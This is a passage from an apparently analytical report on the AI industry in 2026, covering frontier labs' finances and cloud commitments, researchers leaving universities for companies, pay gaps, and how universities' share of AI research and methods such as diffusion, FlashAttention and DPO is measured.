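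Headline losses can mislead even more. Anthropic reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025 and $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of each loss came from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's estimated value rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) excludes this and other non-cash charges and finds an operating profit of $1.62 billion for those six months.

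Google and Meta do not publish separate accounts for their frontier labs. Both can fund these labs from advertising revenue, so the labs need neither outside investors nor customers of their own. Google can also earn money when a competitor succeeds, because it owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it.

### Who depends on whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent in the sense that no technology company controls them, though they may not be able to operate without the large technology companies. The OpenAI nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a special share lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company. Rijo found that an agreement caps Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12%.

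*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Including other deals in the filing, estimates of the total range from $518 billion to about $800 billion, depending on the date and which contracts are counted. Tully's estimate was $630 billion, 70% of which cannot be canceled. By contrast, many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract, and two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) warns that this could squeeze the company badly if demand slows.

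But the suppliers have also come to need the labs. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted business. Epoch AI found in June that the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which leaves them relying more on loans and on customers who pay on time. A large customer can also bargain, and Anthropic buys from three competing clouds and uses several kinds of chip.

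Amazon's position looks safer than Microsoft's. Spread over seven to ten years, Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon come to $11 billion to $16 billion a year, or 7% to 10% of AWS's sales at the rate of early 2026. The minimums for all three clouds come to roughly half of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate. Losing Anthropic would hurt Amazon, but Anthropic might be unable to serve many of its customers without Amazon. The scarcity of AI chips also helps the suppliers. Rental prices for the chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a cloud company that lost a lab could probably have found other buyers. If demand for AI fell, other buyers would be harder to find, and the labs might be unable to make their payments to Microsoft, Amazon and Broadcom.

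Anthropic is trying to depend less on any one supplier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to buy some chips itself and equip data centers that others operate. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Together with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it already held, that is more than $200 billion, enough to pay about three-quarters of the minimums it owes the three cloud providers, or about half of all the commitments on Tully's list that it can't cancel.

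## Where researchers work and what they earn

Companies that spend billions of dollars on chips can also outbid universities for the people who use them. Two 2026 studies tracked the careers of tens of thousands of researchers, and they give a better idea of how common moves from universities to companies are than the famous cases do.

### Matching papers to payrolls

Most earlier studies of the academic "brain drain" relied on surveys or on the affiliations printed on papers. They lost track of anyone who stopped publishing, as many researchers do when they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues calculated the industry shares of 48% in 2001 and 68% in 2019 from the records that American employers file for unemployment insurance. These records cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs and list each person's pay every quarter.

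To find an author in those records, they started with the name and institution on a paper. They searched Census Bureau files for people with that name living within 50 miles of the institution, which often gave several candidates, and kept the one who was on its payroll within two years of the paper. For example, if three people named Wei Chen lived near Pittsburgh and only one drew a salary from Carnegie Mellon, they took that one to be the author.

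The matching worked for 63% of the author names on papers. That rate hardly changed over two decades, so better matching probably doesn't explain the rise in industry's share from 48% to 68%. The size of the share is less certain, because universities pay some PhD students through stipends that never enter the payroll records, and missing those students makes the share look too high. The definition of AI is also broad, since it includes mathematical optimization and data science.

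### Pay

The table gives annual pay in 2015 dollars. Akcigit and colleagues calculated the averages by taking the mean of the logarithm of pay and converting it back to dollars, which keeps a few very high salaries from distorting them.

| | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Men, average, 2001–2010 | $120,000 | $99,000 |
| Men, average, 2011–2021 | $158,000 | $93,000 |
| Women, average, 2001–2010 | $88,000 | $79,000 |
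| Women, average, 2011–2021 | $113,000 | $77,000 |
| 99th percentile, 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 |
| 99th percentile, 2021 | $1.94 million | $392,000 |

At the 99th percentile of earners, the pay gap between industry and academia grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, or by 400%, compared with 75% among scientists in all fields. The study counted about 18,000 AI researchers in industry between 2011 and 2021, so fewer than 200 were in the top 1% at any one time. In those years, the average man earned about 70% more in industry than in academia, and the average woman 47% more.

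The industry figures leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains, so they understate what some people made. They also end in 2021, well before Meta offered experienced researchers seven- and eight-figure pay (Sternlicht, 2025, *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*).

Average pay for AI researchers in universities fell 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021. The field grew quickly and took on more PhD students and part-time teachers, who earn less, so the drop probably doesn't mean that professors took pay cuts. The average professor earns $155,000, according to Sternlicht, and a PhD graduate in a corporate research job can earn up to five times that.

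### Who leaves, and for which companies

Few AI researchers leave universities in any one year, but the annual share who moved to another kind of employer rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, although 2010 was a low point after the financial crisis. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

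PhD students on a university payroll count as academics in these data, so a new graduate who joins a company counts as a departure. Many of the young people recorded as leaving academia probably never had a faculty job.

Some academics work for companies without leaving their universities. The share of university AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. These figures come from payroll records, which don't include consulting fees, so the true shares are higher.

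Young researchers increasingly moved to what Akcigit and colleagues call incumbents, firms more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees. The share of academics under 40 who moved to an incumbent rose from 2.6% a year to 3.8% after 2017, while the share who moved to other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link this to the transformer, which favored companies that already had data and large computers. The age cutoff could also explain part of the rise. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so moves to Google probably began counting as moves to an incumbent just as the rate jumped. Facebook, founded in 2004, was too young to be an incumbent at any point in the data. The rise in departures is well supported, but the split between old and new firms does not reliably show which companies were hiring.

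### What an accepted paper is worth

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) focused on Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. They collected papers from 89 computer science conferences and matched the authors to LinkedIn profiles by name and employer. The profiles provided job histories up to 2023 for about 150,000 people worldwide, 45% of whom had lived or worked in the United States.

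Researchers who publish on AI are more likely to work for these six firms. Each AI paper that a PhD student had published by graduation was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point increase in the chance of a first job at one of them, which is 9% of the average chance. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs instead. But students who already want to work at Google may choose to write AI papers, so the papers did not necessarily lead to the jobs.

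To come closer to measuring cause and effect, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences. ICLR publishes every submission, including rejected ones, with the referees' scores. The scores run from 1 to 10, and a 6 means just good enough. ICLR accepted more than 80% of the papers with an average above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, the decision depended a good deal on which editor handled them. In 2014, another leading conference, NeurIPS, had some papers judged twice, and the second editor rejected 60% of those the first had accepted.

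Because of this element of luck, researchers can compare similar people who got different results. Miserocchi and colleagues started with about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and excluded those who already worked at one of the six firms. They then measured how much more often accepted authors later joined one of those firms than rejected authors did.

Accepted authors had better papers and stronger careers to begin with, so the study weighted the rejected authors to make the two groups comparable. It estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the referees' scores and the author's age, education, earlier papers and earlier jobs. Each accepted author had a weight of 1, and each rejected author had a weight of p/(1 − p). A rejected author with a 75% chance of acceptance therefore had a weight of 3, and one with a 20% chance had a weight of 0.25. Before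 weighting, the most common referee score for a paper averaged 6.3 among accepted authors and 4.0 among rejected ones. After weighting, the average was the same for both groups.

Having a paper accepted at the conference raised a researcher's chance of working at one of the six firms by 2.9 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. Without weighting, the average increase was 2.4 points, about 1.5 times the rate at which rejected authors moved. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points after three years, compared with about 2 points for people in permanent academic jobs. Among students and postdocs, an accepted paper made men more likely to join a large firm, while it made women about 7 points more likely to get a tenure-track job and had no lasting effect on whether they joined a large firm.

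The weighting can't remove every difference between accepted and rejected papers. The accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores, and editors may have noticed qualities that the scores missed, so the study could overstate what a publication is worth. However, many rejected authors later publish the same paper elsewhere, which probably lowers the estimate. The estimate is therefore rough, but the large companies seem to have been recruiting on the same evidence of ability that universities use, often before people had finished their training.

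### What happens to their papers

Both studies found that researchers who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to industry with people of the same age and field who moved between academic jobs in the same year. Three years later, those who had gone to industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers a year relative to the others, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish at all in a given year. They received more than six times as many patents, though from a low base, since their chance of getting one in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. They earned 63% more than people who had stayed in universities, while the equivalent gain for scientists in general was 23%.

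Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined one of the six firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, the company researchers were publishing 57% fewer papers relative to the professors. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. The two studies used different records and comparison groups, so their agreement makes a large fall in publishing quite believable.

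At least in AI, the papers that people still published after joining the six firms were no worse on average. These researchers became more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth by citations, though that comparison includes only authors with at least one cited paper. They also became about 10 percentage points less likely to have any cited paper. Within AI, their output fell least in language research, where companies had the clearest advantage in computing. In the rest of computer science, the areas with the largest falls included databases, robotics and security.

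From these declines, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from public research because researchers joined the six firms instead of universities, along with 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. It will be too high if people published more than usual to get hired before the move, and too low if their output would have kept growing at its earlier rate.

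The calculation also assumes that everyone who joined a large firm could have had a university job, but there weren't enough of those. Only 15% of the PhD graduates of 2020 were on the tenure track three years later, and a university that lost a candidate to Google usually hired someone else, who also wrote papers. The estimate therefore probably overstates what universities lost, though it leaves out hiring by all the other companies, which would raise it. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, NeurIPS alone accepted 5,823 papers in 2025. The missing AI papers would be less than a fifth of that. The larger loss may be the knowledge that companies don't publish, which a count of papers leaves out.

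### Why the PhD figures differ

The best-known statistic about the brain drain is the share of new AI PhDs who take jobs in industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who wrote the Brookings paper, put it at 21% in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. In Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), 40.9% went to industry and 41.6% to academia in 2011, compared with 70.7% and 20% in 2022. These figures seem to conflict with those in the two career studies because each measures something different.

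| Who is in the count | When | Share in industry |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs | First job after the degree | 21% in 2004, about 70% in 2020 |
| Computer science PhDs worldwide who have published at a conference | Three years after the degree | 39% of 2005 graduates, 53% of 2020 graduates |
| The same people, at the six large firms only | Three years after the degree | 5% of 2005 graduates, 11% of 2020 graduates |
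| Everyone in the US whose papers are mostly on AI | Any point in a career | 48% in 2001, 68% in 2019 |

Akcigit and colleagues count everyone at work, including people who finished training decades ago and people without a PhD. A share measured this way changes slowly, and it can start at 48% even when only about a fifth of new PhDs are going to companies.

Industry's share of new AI PhDs was well below its share of computer science PhDs in the mid-2000s and well above it by 2020. Timing explains part of the early difference, because the computer science figure is measured three years after graduation, when some graduates have moved from a university research post to a company. But that should also have raised the computer science figure for 2020, which was lower than the AI figure. The most likely explanation is that AI went from being one of the more academic parts of computer science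 in 2004, with few commercial uses, to the part companies wanted most by 2020. This fits the finding that AI papers are now associated with jobs at large firms and other papers with university posts.

The rise from 21% to 70% therefore describes AI graduates fairly but overstates the change in computer science as a whole. The placement figures quoted here also stop by 2022, too early to show whether the boom after ChatGPT drew more graduates into industry or some turned back toward universities.

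### Professors since ChatGPT

The two career studies measure only the first shift. Akcigit and colleagues' data end in 2021, before ChatGPT. Miserocchi and colleagues' data run to 2023, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among their six firms, so a researcher who left Google for OpenAI would appear to have moved down.

For the years since then, the evidence is mostly lists compiled by reporters. A rough count by *The Atlantic* found more than 80 current or former professors at just four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. The Information reported in July 2026 that departures had sped up that year, and 张 gives the names from its report in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois had gone to Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli, a physicist, to Anthropic. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had joined Google DeepMind on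 sabbatical. Koyejo had supervised the PhD student who developed the larger Marin model.

The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year, according to Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded start-ups. Four companies now employ more than a third as many professors as left in those 15 years. The comparison is loose, because *The Atlantic*'s figure for the four companies includes people from other fields and some who may have left their universities long ago. Neither that figure nor a list of four names shows the rate at which professors are leaving.

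Fields outside computer science are losing people too. Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia between May and July 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs, according to *AI poaching*, a *Washington Post* report reprinted by Jewish World Review. Stanford's business school has two professors away this academic year, and its dean, Sarah Soule, says she worries about losing faculty to the labs (The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026)). The first researchers to leave universities for the frontier labs were mostly people who could build AI systems, but the labs also want people who can study the consequences of those systems.

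Many of these professors are formally on leave, so the loss to universities depends partly on how many return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that he expected most colleagues who went to a lab on sabbatical to stay there. That is consistent with Akcigit and colleagues' data, in which 70% of leavers were still in industry after five years, though those people had changed jobs rather than taken leave. Professors also worry about losing students. Naomi Saphra, who was about to start at Boston University, told The Information that she would have to consider whether applicants were likely to leave early for a company.

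A Carnegie Endowment study published in September 2026 provides broader but less direct evidence. It sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS in 2025 and recorded where they worked. Google was the leading institution in 2022, and Peking University was in 2025. Between those years, the share of authors working in the United States fell from 46% to 34%, while China's share rose from 27% to 41%.

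Google's fall from first place is consistent with frontier labs publishing less, but China's growth could have produced the same result without any change at Google, and the ranking alone can't separate the two explanations. Carnegie Endowment treats NeurIPS authors as the people most likely to advance the technology. That assumption is weaker than it was in 2017, because researchers who join a frontier lab and stop publishing drop out of the sample. Most frontier labs are American, so the sample probably misses more of these researchers in the United States than in China, and the study may understate how much AI talent works in the United States.

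These counts also can't track researchers who move between labs, which Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes as happening now. There is good evidence that professors are moving to the frontier labs, and suggestive evidence that they are moving faster than before. The share of university researchers who have moved there is still unknown.

### Money or chips

People who leave universities for the labs usually cite research resources. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget needed to research the safety of frontier models, according to 爱范儿. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment. The complaint is fair, since most academics have between one and eight chips for a project. But resources are also a more respectable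 reason to give than pay, which can rise fivefold when a professor moves to a lab.

Companies that pay the most also tend to have the most chips, so it is hard to tell statistically whether researchers move for pay or for computing power. Akcigit and colleagues measured pay but not access to computing. Top pay in industry began to climb in the early 2010s, but moves to large, established firms sped up only after 2017, when the transformer made big computers more useful. If researchers had cared only about money, the moves might have sped up sooner. This timing is weak evidence that computing mattered too, and the uncertainty over how Google was classified makes it hard to rely on.

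Hedge funds were offering some new PhDs more than $1 million a year, Sternlicht reports, but this did not empty computer science departments. Many people who could have had that money evidently preferred research, so pay alone wasn't enough to move them. The sale of DeepMind in 2014 also suggests that computing power mattered, because Hassabis turned down a higher price from Facebook partly to get Google's chips.

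Money seems to matter more at the start of a career. PhD students live on stipends of about $40,000. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, told Sternlicht that "the biggest thing to me is the salaries" and described a student with no professional experience who dropped out for a six-figure job at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Access to chips is also unlikely to be decisive for economists, who can study the labor market without a large cluster, but the labs can offer them higher pay and data on how people use AI. Stanford's dean mentioned the prospect of shares in companies that were about to go public, along with data and computing power.

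Access to chips probably attracts established computer scientists more than pay does, because they had already turned down well-paid jobs. Until recently, those who joined a company could often keep a part-time university post, as Hinton and LeCun did. Anasse Bari of New York University thinks this has become rarer as companies pay for full-time commitment, though other professors told Sternlicht they had seen no change.

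Some academics turn the labs down. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Universities can still recruit. Johns Hopkins received hundreds of applications for posts in its new AI institute, which plans to hire more than 100 professors.

What universities can do about it depends partly on how much researchers leave for pay and how much for computing power. Raising the pay of 100 professors from $155,000 to five times that would cost $62 million a year. Renting 1,000 H100s around the clock would cost $13 million to $26 million a year at the prices Denain and Wu assume for the labs. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* argues against competing on pay, because science needs a broad range of researchers more than a few highly paid ones. Chips look like the better purchase,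 but OpenAI was using about 1,700 times as many at the end of 2025. A cluster of 1,000 might keep a professor who studies how models work, but it would not bring back one who wants to train the largest models.

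## What universities still contribute to AI research

Universities train few of the leading models and have lost many researchers to companies, but they still write most AI papers. Researchers published about 258,000 English-language papers on AI in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2013. By Stanford HAI's count, universities produced 68.1% of them, government institutions 12.4%, companies 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%. These shares exclude papers whose authors' institutions are unknown. In the United States, companies produced about a quarter of the papers.

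Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Universities produced the most papers on the list every year from 2021 to 2024, while the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The 2024 company count must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone had authors on seven of that year's 100 papers and Microsoft on five.

### How to count a company paper

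Estimates of the share of papers with company authors vary widely. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) mentions an informal count that put it at 45% in 2018 at ICML, a leading conference. Another count put it at 22% for ICML and NeurIPS together in 2019. The share almost certainly didn't halve in a year, so the counts probably used different rules.

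Many studies count a paper as a company paper if at least one author works for a company. The alternative is to divide each paper equally among its authors, and each author's share equally among their employers. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) gives the example of a paper by LeCun, who worked for both New York University and Facebook, and someone from Google. Each author gets half the paper, and LeCun's half is split between the university and Facebook, so companies get three-quarters of the paper and universities get one-quarter. Under the first method, the paper counts in full for both companies and universities.

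Counting every paper with at least one company author as a company paper gives companies a much higher share, because so much of their work is joint. In 2019, over 40% of papers at five computer vision conferences had a company author, but 37% of all papers had both company and university authors. Those joint papers had six authors on average. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined 20,549 papers from two other conferences and found that academics led most of the joint ones.

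| Source | Papers | Rule | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotseruba and colleagues | Five computer vision conferences, 2019 | Any company author | Over 40% |
| Ahmed, Das and colleagues | Ten leading AI conferences, 2022 | Any company author | 37% |
| Akcigit and colleagues | AI papers, about 2019 | Each author's employer | 32% |
| Stanford HAI | AI papers of all kinds, 2024 | Sector of the institution | 11.5% |

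Companies' measured share of AI research also depends on which papers are counted. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, collected about 77,000 AI papers from journals and conferences since 2012. Companies contributed to only 7% of them, compared with 19% of papers from five leading conferences, classified in the same way. Companies concentrate on the most prestigious conferences, while much academic work appears in journals and at smaller meetings.

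In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) found that 37% of papers at the leading conferences had a company author in 2022, up from 29% in 2018. Companies' share also grew when the researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors.

### Which universities lost ground

Ahmed and Wahed studied how the rise of deep learning, the use of large neural networks, affected different kinds of institution. They gathered 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and 47 covered subjects that deep learning had hardly touched, such as mobile computing.

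Companies might have been publishing more in every part of computer science after 2012, so comparing AI conferences before and after AlexNet's win that year would not have isolated the effect of deep learning. The study instead compared each AI conference with a mixture of the 47 other conferences, chosen to match its record before 2012 as closely as possible. It used that mixture to predict how many papers each group of institutions would have published after 2012 without deep learning. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

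| Group | Any-author rule | Divided among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

*Estimated change in papers per AI conference per year after 2012, compared with the prediction*

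The column that divides papers among authors is more informative, because the any-author rule counts a paper by Stanford and Google as a gain for both. Companies increased their presence mainly through such joint papers. They published about 41 more of these per conference per year than predicted, 26 of them with the top 50 universities, but only eight more papers on their own. When each paper is counted only once, the universities in the table together lost about 13 papers per conference per year, even though the top 50 gained. Companies of all sizes gained about 26.

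Two checks support the timing. The method found no effect at software engineering conferences, and none when Ahmed and Wahed tested a false breakthrough date of 2009. There is less evidence for their preferred explanation, unequal access to computing power. It rests partly on a text analysis of papers, which found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities did. But companies also paid more and had more data, and the method can't separate these advantages from computing power. The university rankings date from 2018, so some universities may have reached the top group partly because they had benefited from deep learning. That would exaggerate the gap between the top group and the others, though the gap would probably exist anyway.

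### Citations and novelty

In Färber and Tampakis' collection, AI papers by companies alone had 84 citations on average, compared with 70 for joint company-university papers and about 17 for university papers. The gap was specific to AI, since company papers in electrical engineering had slightly fewer citations than university papers. It was also recent, as papers from the three groups had nearly the same number of citations in 2012. This may be why an earlier study of papers from 2004 to 2016 found no real difference.

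Most of the citation gap between company and university papers comes from a few famous papers. At five leading conferences, company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but the median was five for both. In the main collection, leaving out Google lowers the company average from 84 to 41, and leaving out the three companies that publish most lowers it to 24, compared with 17 for universities. Papers from Google, Microsoft and Facebook received almost 80% of the citations to company papers.

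Computer vision shows a similar pattern. Kotseruba and colleagues looked at 14,686 papers from 2010 to 2019 and counted only citations from within that set. Papers by companies alone averaged 23 citations, more than twice as many as the others. Yet academics wrote 67 of the 100 most influential papers of the decade, only slightly below their 73% share of all the papers. Kotseruba and colleagues also checked whether companies were cited more because they released more code, but both sectors released it at about the same rate.

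In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the novelty of a paper's ideas by looking at the sources it cites, rather than how often it is cited. A paper scores highly if it combines sources that other papers rarely cite together. In 2020 the median score for university teams was 2.8 times that for company teams. Companies did better on another measure, which rewards papers that later authors cite without also citing the older work behind them. Companies also built 25 state-of-the-art models in 2022, compared with two from universities.

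The novelty result is plausible but weaker than it sounds. A university group that applies a standard neural network to hospital records will cite medical journals and machine-learning papers together, and will get a high novelty score without having invented anything. The score is evidence that academics connect AI with a wider range of subjects, but not that they have more of the ideas that make models better. Joint papers scored no higher for novelty than company papers, so academics seem to work on more conventional subjects when they work with companies, or companies choose partners who already do.

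### Fewer kinds of question

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured the diversity of AI research topics directly. They used software to sort AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into 557 topics, based on the words in their abstracts. They then measured diversity in several ways, including how evenly the papers were spread across the topics and how different the topics were from one another.

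By most of these measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and leveled off around 2017, so the question mark in the paper's title is fair. Because the number of papers was growing very fast, though, one might have expected the range of subjects to keep widening.

Company research was narrower than other research. Random samples of 1,000 papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure than samples of the same size without them. Companies published more than their share on advertising, recommendation systems and computer chips, while academics published more on medical imaging, health care, law and ethics. The evidence was weaker in a test that compared individual organizations and adjusted for how much each one published. Companies were less diverse in most of the test's 18 versions, but the difference from other institutions was statistically clear in only five.

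In that test, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the institutions with the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities gained most from deep learning and write many of the joint papers. The variety in academic AI therefore seems to come largely from less famous universities, which Ahmed and Wahed found were losing their place at the leading conferences.

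Other studies find that companies and universities work on much the same things. Kotseruba and colleagues found similar trends in both, but they sorted all of computer vision into only 20 topics, which would hide most differences. Ahmed and colleagues found similar subjects at the main AI conferences. The two sectors differed more in research on the ethical and social effects of AI. Company papers concentrated on technical questions such as how to explain a model's output, while academic papers dealt more with human rights and the environment. Only 34.5% of the companies that published on AI had published any research on these effects between 2010 and 2022, but company researchers were among the authors of half of the 50 most-cited papers at three specialist conferences.

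### Three methods that started at universities

Tracing particular methods is one way to find out whether the leading models use academic ideas, which publication counts can't show. The three methods below all started mainly at Stanford or Berkeley.

| Method | University authors | Early use by companies | Where some of them went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Stanford and Berkeley, 2015; Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, Stanford, 2019; Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, Berkeley, 2020 | OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, 2022 | Sohl-Dickstein to Google, then Anthropic; Song to OpenAI, then Meta; Ho to Google, then a start-up; Jain to a start-up |
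| FlashAttention | Tri Dao, Daniel Fu, Ermon and Christopher Ré, Stanford, and Atri Rudra, University at Buffalo, 2022 | PyTorch, the programming toolkit that Meta started, 2023 | Dao and Fu to professorships, and to the cloud company Together AI |
| Direct preference optimization | Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell, Ermon, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn, Stanford, 2023 | Meta's Llama 3, 2024 | Rafailov to the start-up Thinking Machines; Sharma to Google DeepMind; Mitchell to OpenAI |

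Diffusion is a way to generate images. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in many small steps until nothing else is left, and a neural network learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the network starts from noise and removes it little by little. The method attracted little attention until the Berkeley group produced high-quality images with it in 2020, and less than two years later OpenAI and Google had built products or prototypes on it. It is the most original of the three, but most leading language models don't generate text this way, so it has mainly influenced image and video generation.

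FlashAttention makes transformers faster without changing their results. A transformer compares each piece of a text with the others, and the table of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Chips used to write this table to their large, slow memory and read it back, which took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention does the work in blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory and never stores the whole table. In the paper's tests, a GPT-2 model trained about three times as fast as with a standard program. Because PyTorch includes FlashAttention, many developers use it without choosing to.

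Direct preference optimization is a form of post-training. Companies had been training a separate model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then rewarding the main model for answers that scored well. The Stanford group showed that a developer could skip the separate model. For each pair of answers, training adjusts the main model to reduce

−log σ(β(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ belongs to the answer people preferred and r₂ to the one they rejected. Each r is the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give that answer than it was before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The quantity falls as the preferred answer becomes relatively more likely. Meta chose the method for Llama 3 because it needed less computation than the usual one and worked better, particularly at following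 instructions.

FlashAttention and direct preference optimization both improved on methods that companies had developed. Google researchers designed the transformer, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had done much of the early work on training models from human preferences. In both cases, academics found a way to do the same thing with less computing power. Most academics had few chips, so they had good reason to look for such methods, which are even more useful to a company with a million chips.

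Nine of the people in the table were students or early-career researchers when they did the work. Seven of them went to companies, and the other two became professors with second jobs at companies. Ermon, a professor who worked on all three methods, also co-founded a company. I would expect anyone in the field to name these three successes, so they don't show how often academic work reaches the labs. They do suggest that when it does, the researchers tend to take jobs at companies too.

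### Research that nobody publishes

Every count in this section leaves out unpublished company research. Researchers publish much less after they join a company, and frontier labs have strong commercial reasons to keep their best methods private. Universities gain little from secrecy, so the published record overstates their share of AI research by an unknown amount.

The error is probably small for papers in general. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing, which would hardly change a total of 258,000. But the error could be large for the most important work. If companies had published a dozen more of their major findings from 2024, the list of the 100 most-cited papers might look quite different. The number of company papers on that list fell from 19 to six, which is consistent with companies starting to hold back their best work, though better papers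 from universities would have had the same effect.

The work that reaches conferences has become easier to check. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers that both used public data and released their code rose from 11% to 64%. They estimate that the share of results other researchers could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%, but that estimate assumes success rates from an earlier test of only 22 papers. Over the same years, the developers of the largest models stopped disclosing how they trained them.

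Secrecy also hides some of what universities contribute. When a lab uses an academic method in a closed model and publishes nothing about it, the academics get no citation. Outsiders know that Llama 3 used direct preference optimization because Meta described the model's training in detail, but they can't tell how many closed models use that method or one derived from it.

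## Who saw the shift coming

A complete forecast of the two shifts would have contained four claims:

- the leading work would leave universities;
- computing power, and the money to buy it, would be the cause;
- only a few organizations would remain at the front;
- new labs devoted to general AI would rival the large technology companies.

Anyone who had made all four claims in 2010 would have described 2026 fairly well, although universities still write most AI papers, some followers are only months behind the leading labs, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on larger companies for chips.

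The date of a forecast matters as much as its wording. By the end of 2013, newspapers were reporting that well-known professors had joined Google and Facebook. A writer who worried in 2016 about staff leaving universities was therefore describing a visible problem. To make a forecast, the writer had to say why staff were leaving or where the trend would end. Computing power became an obvious explanation in May 2018, when OpenAI published figures on how fast training runs were growing. The success of new labs stayed uncertain the longest, since none had the leading language model until about 2020.

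### Why old forecasts look better than they were

Thousands of people have written about the future of AI, and readers remember the ones who turned out to be right. If 200 people had tossed a coin to accept or reject each of the four claims, about 12 would have got all four right, and their old blog posts would now look impressive. People also quote the sentence that came true and leave out the rest of the document.

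A fairer method is to score everything in a whole document. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, does this for a debate that began in 2008. For each disagreement, it considers whose followers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years. This still takes a lot of judgment. Several commenters scored some points the other way based on the same passages, and one suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology if people still argue about how it turned out.

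### The 2008 debate

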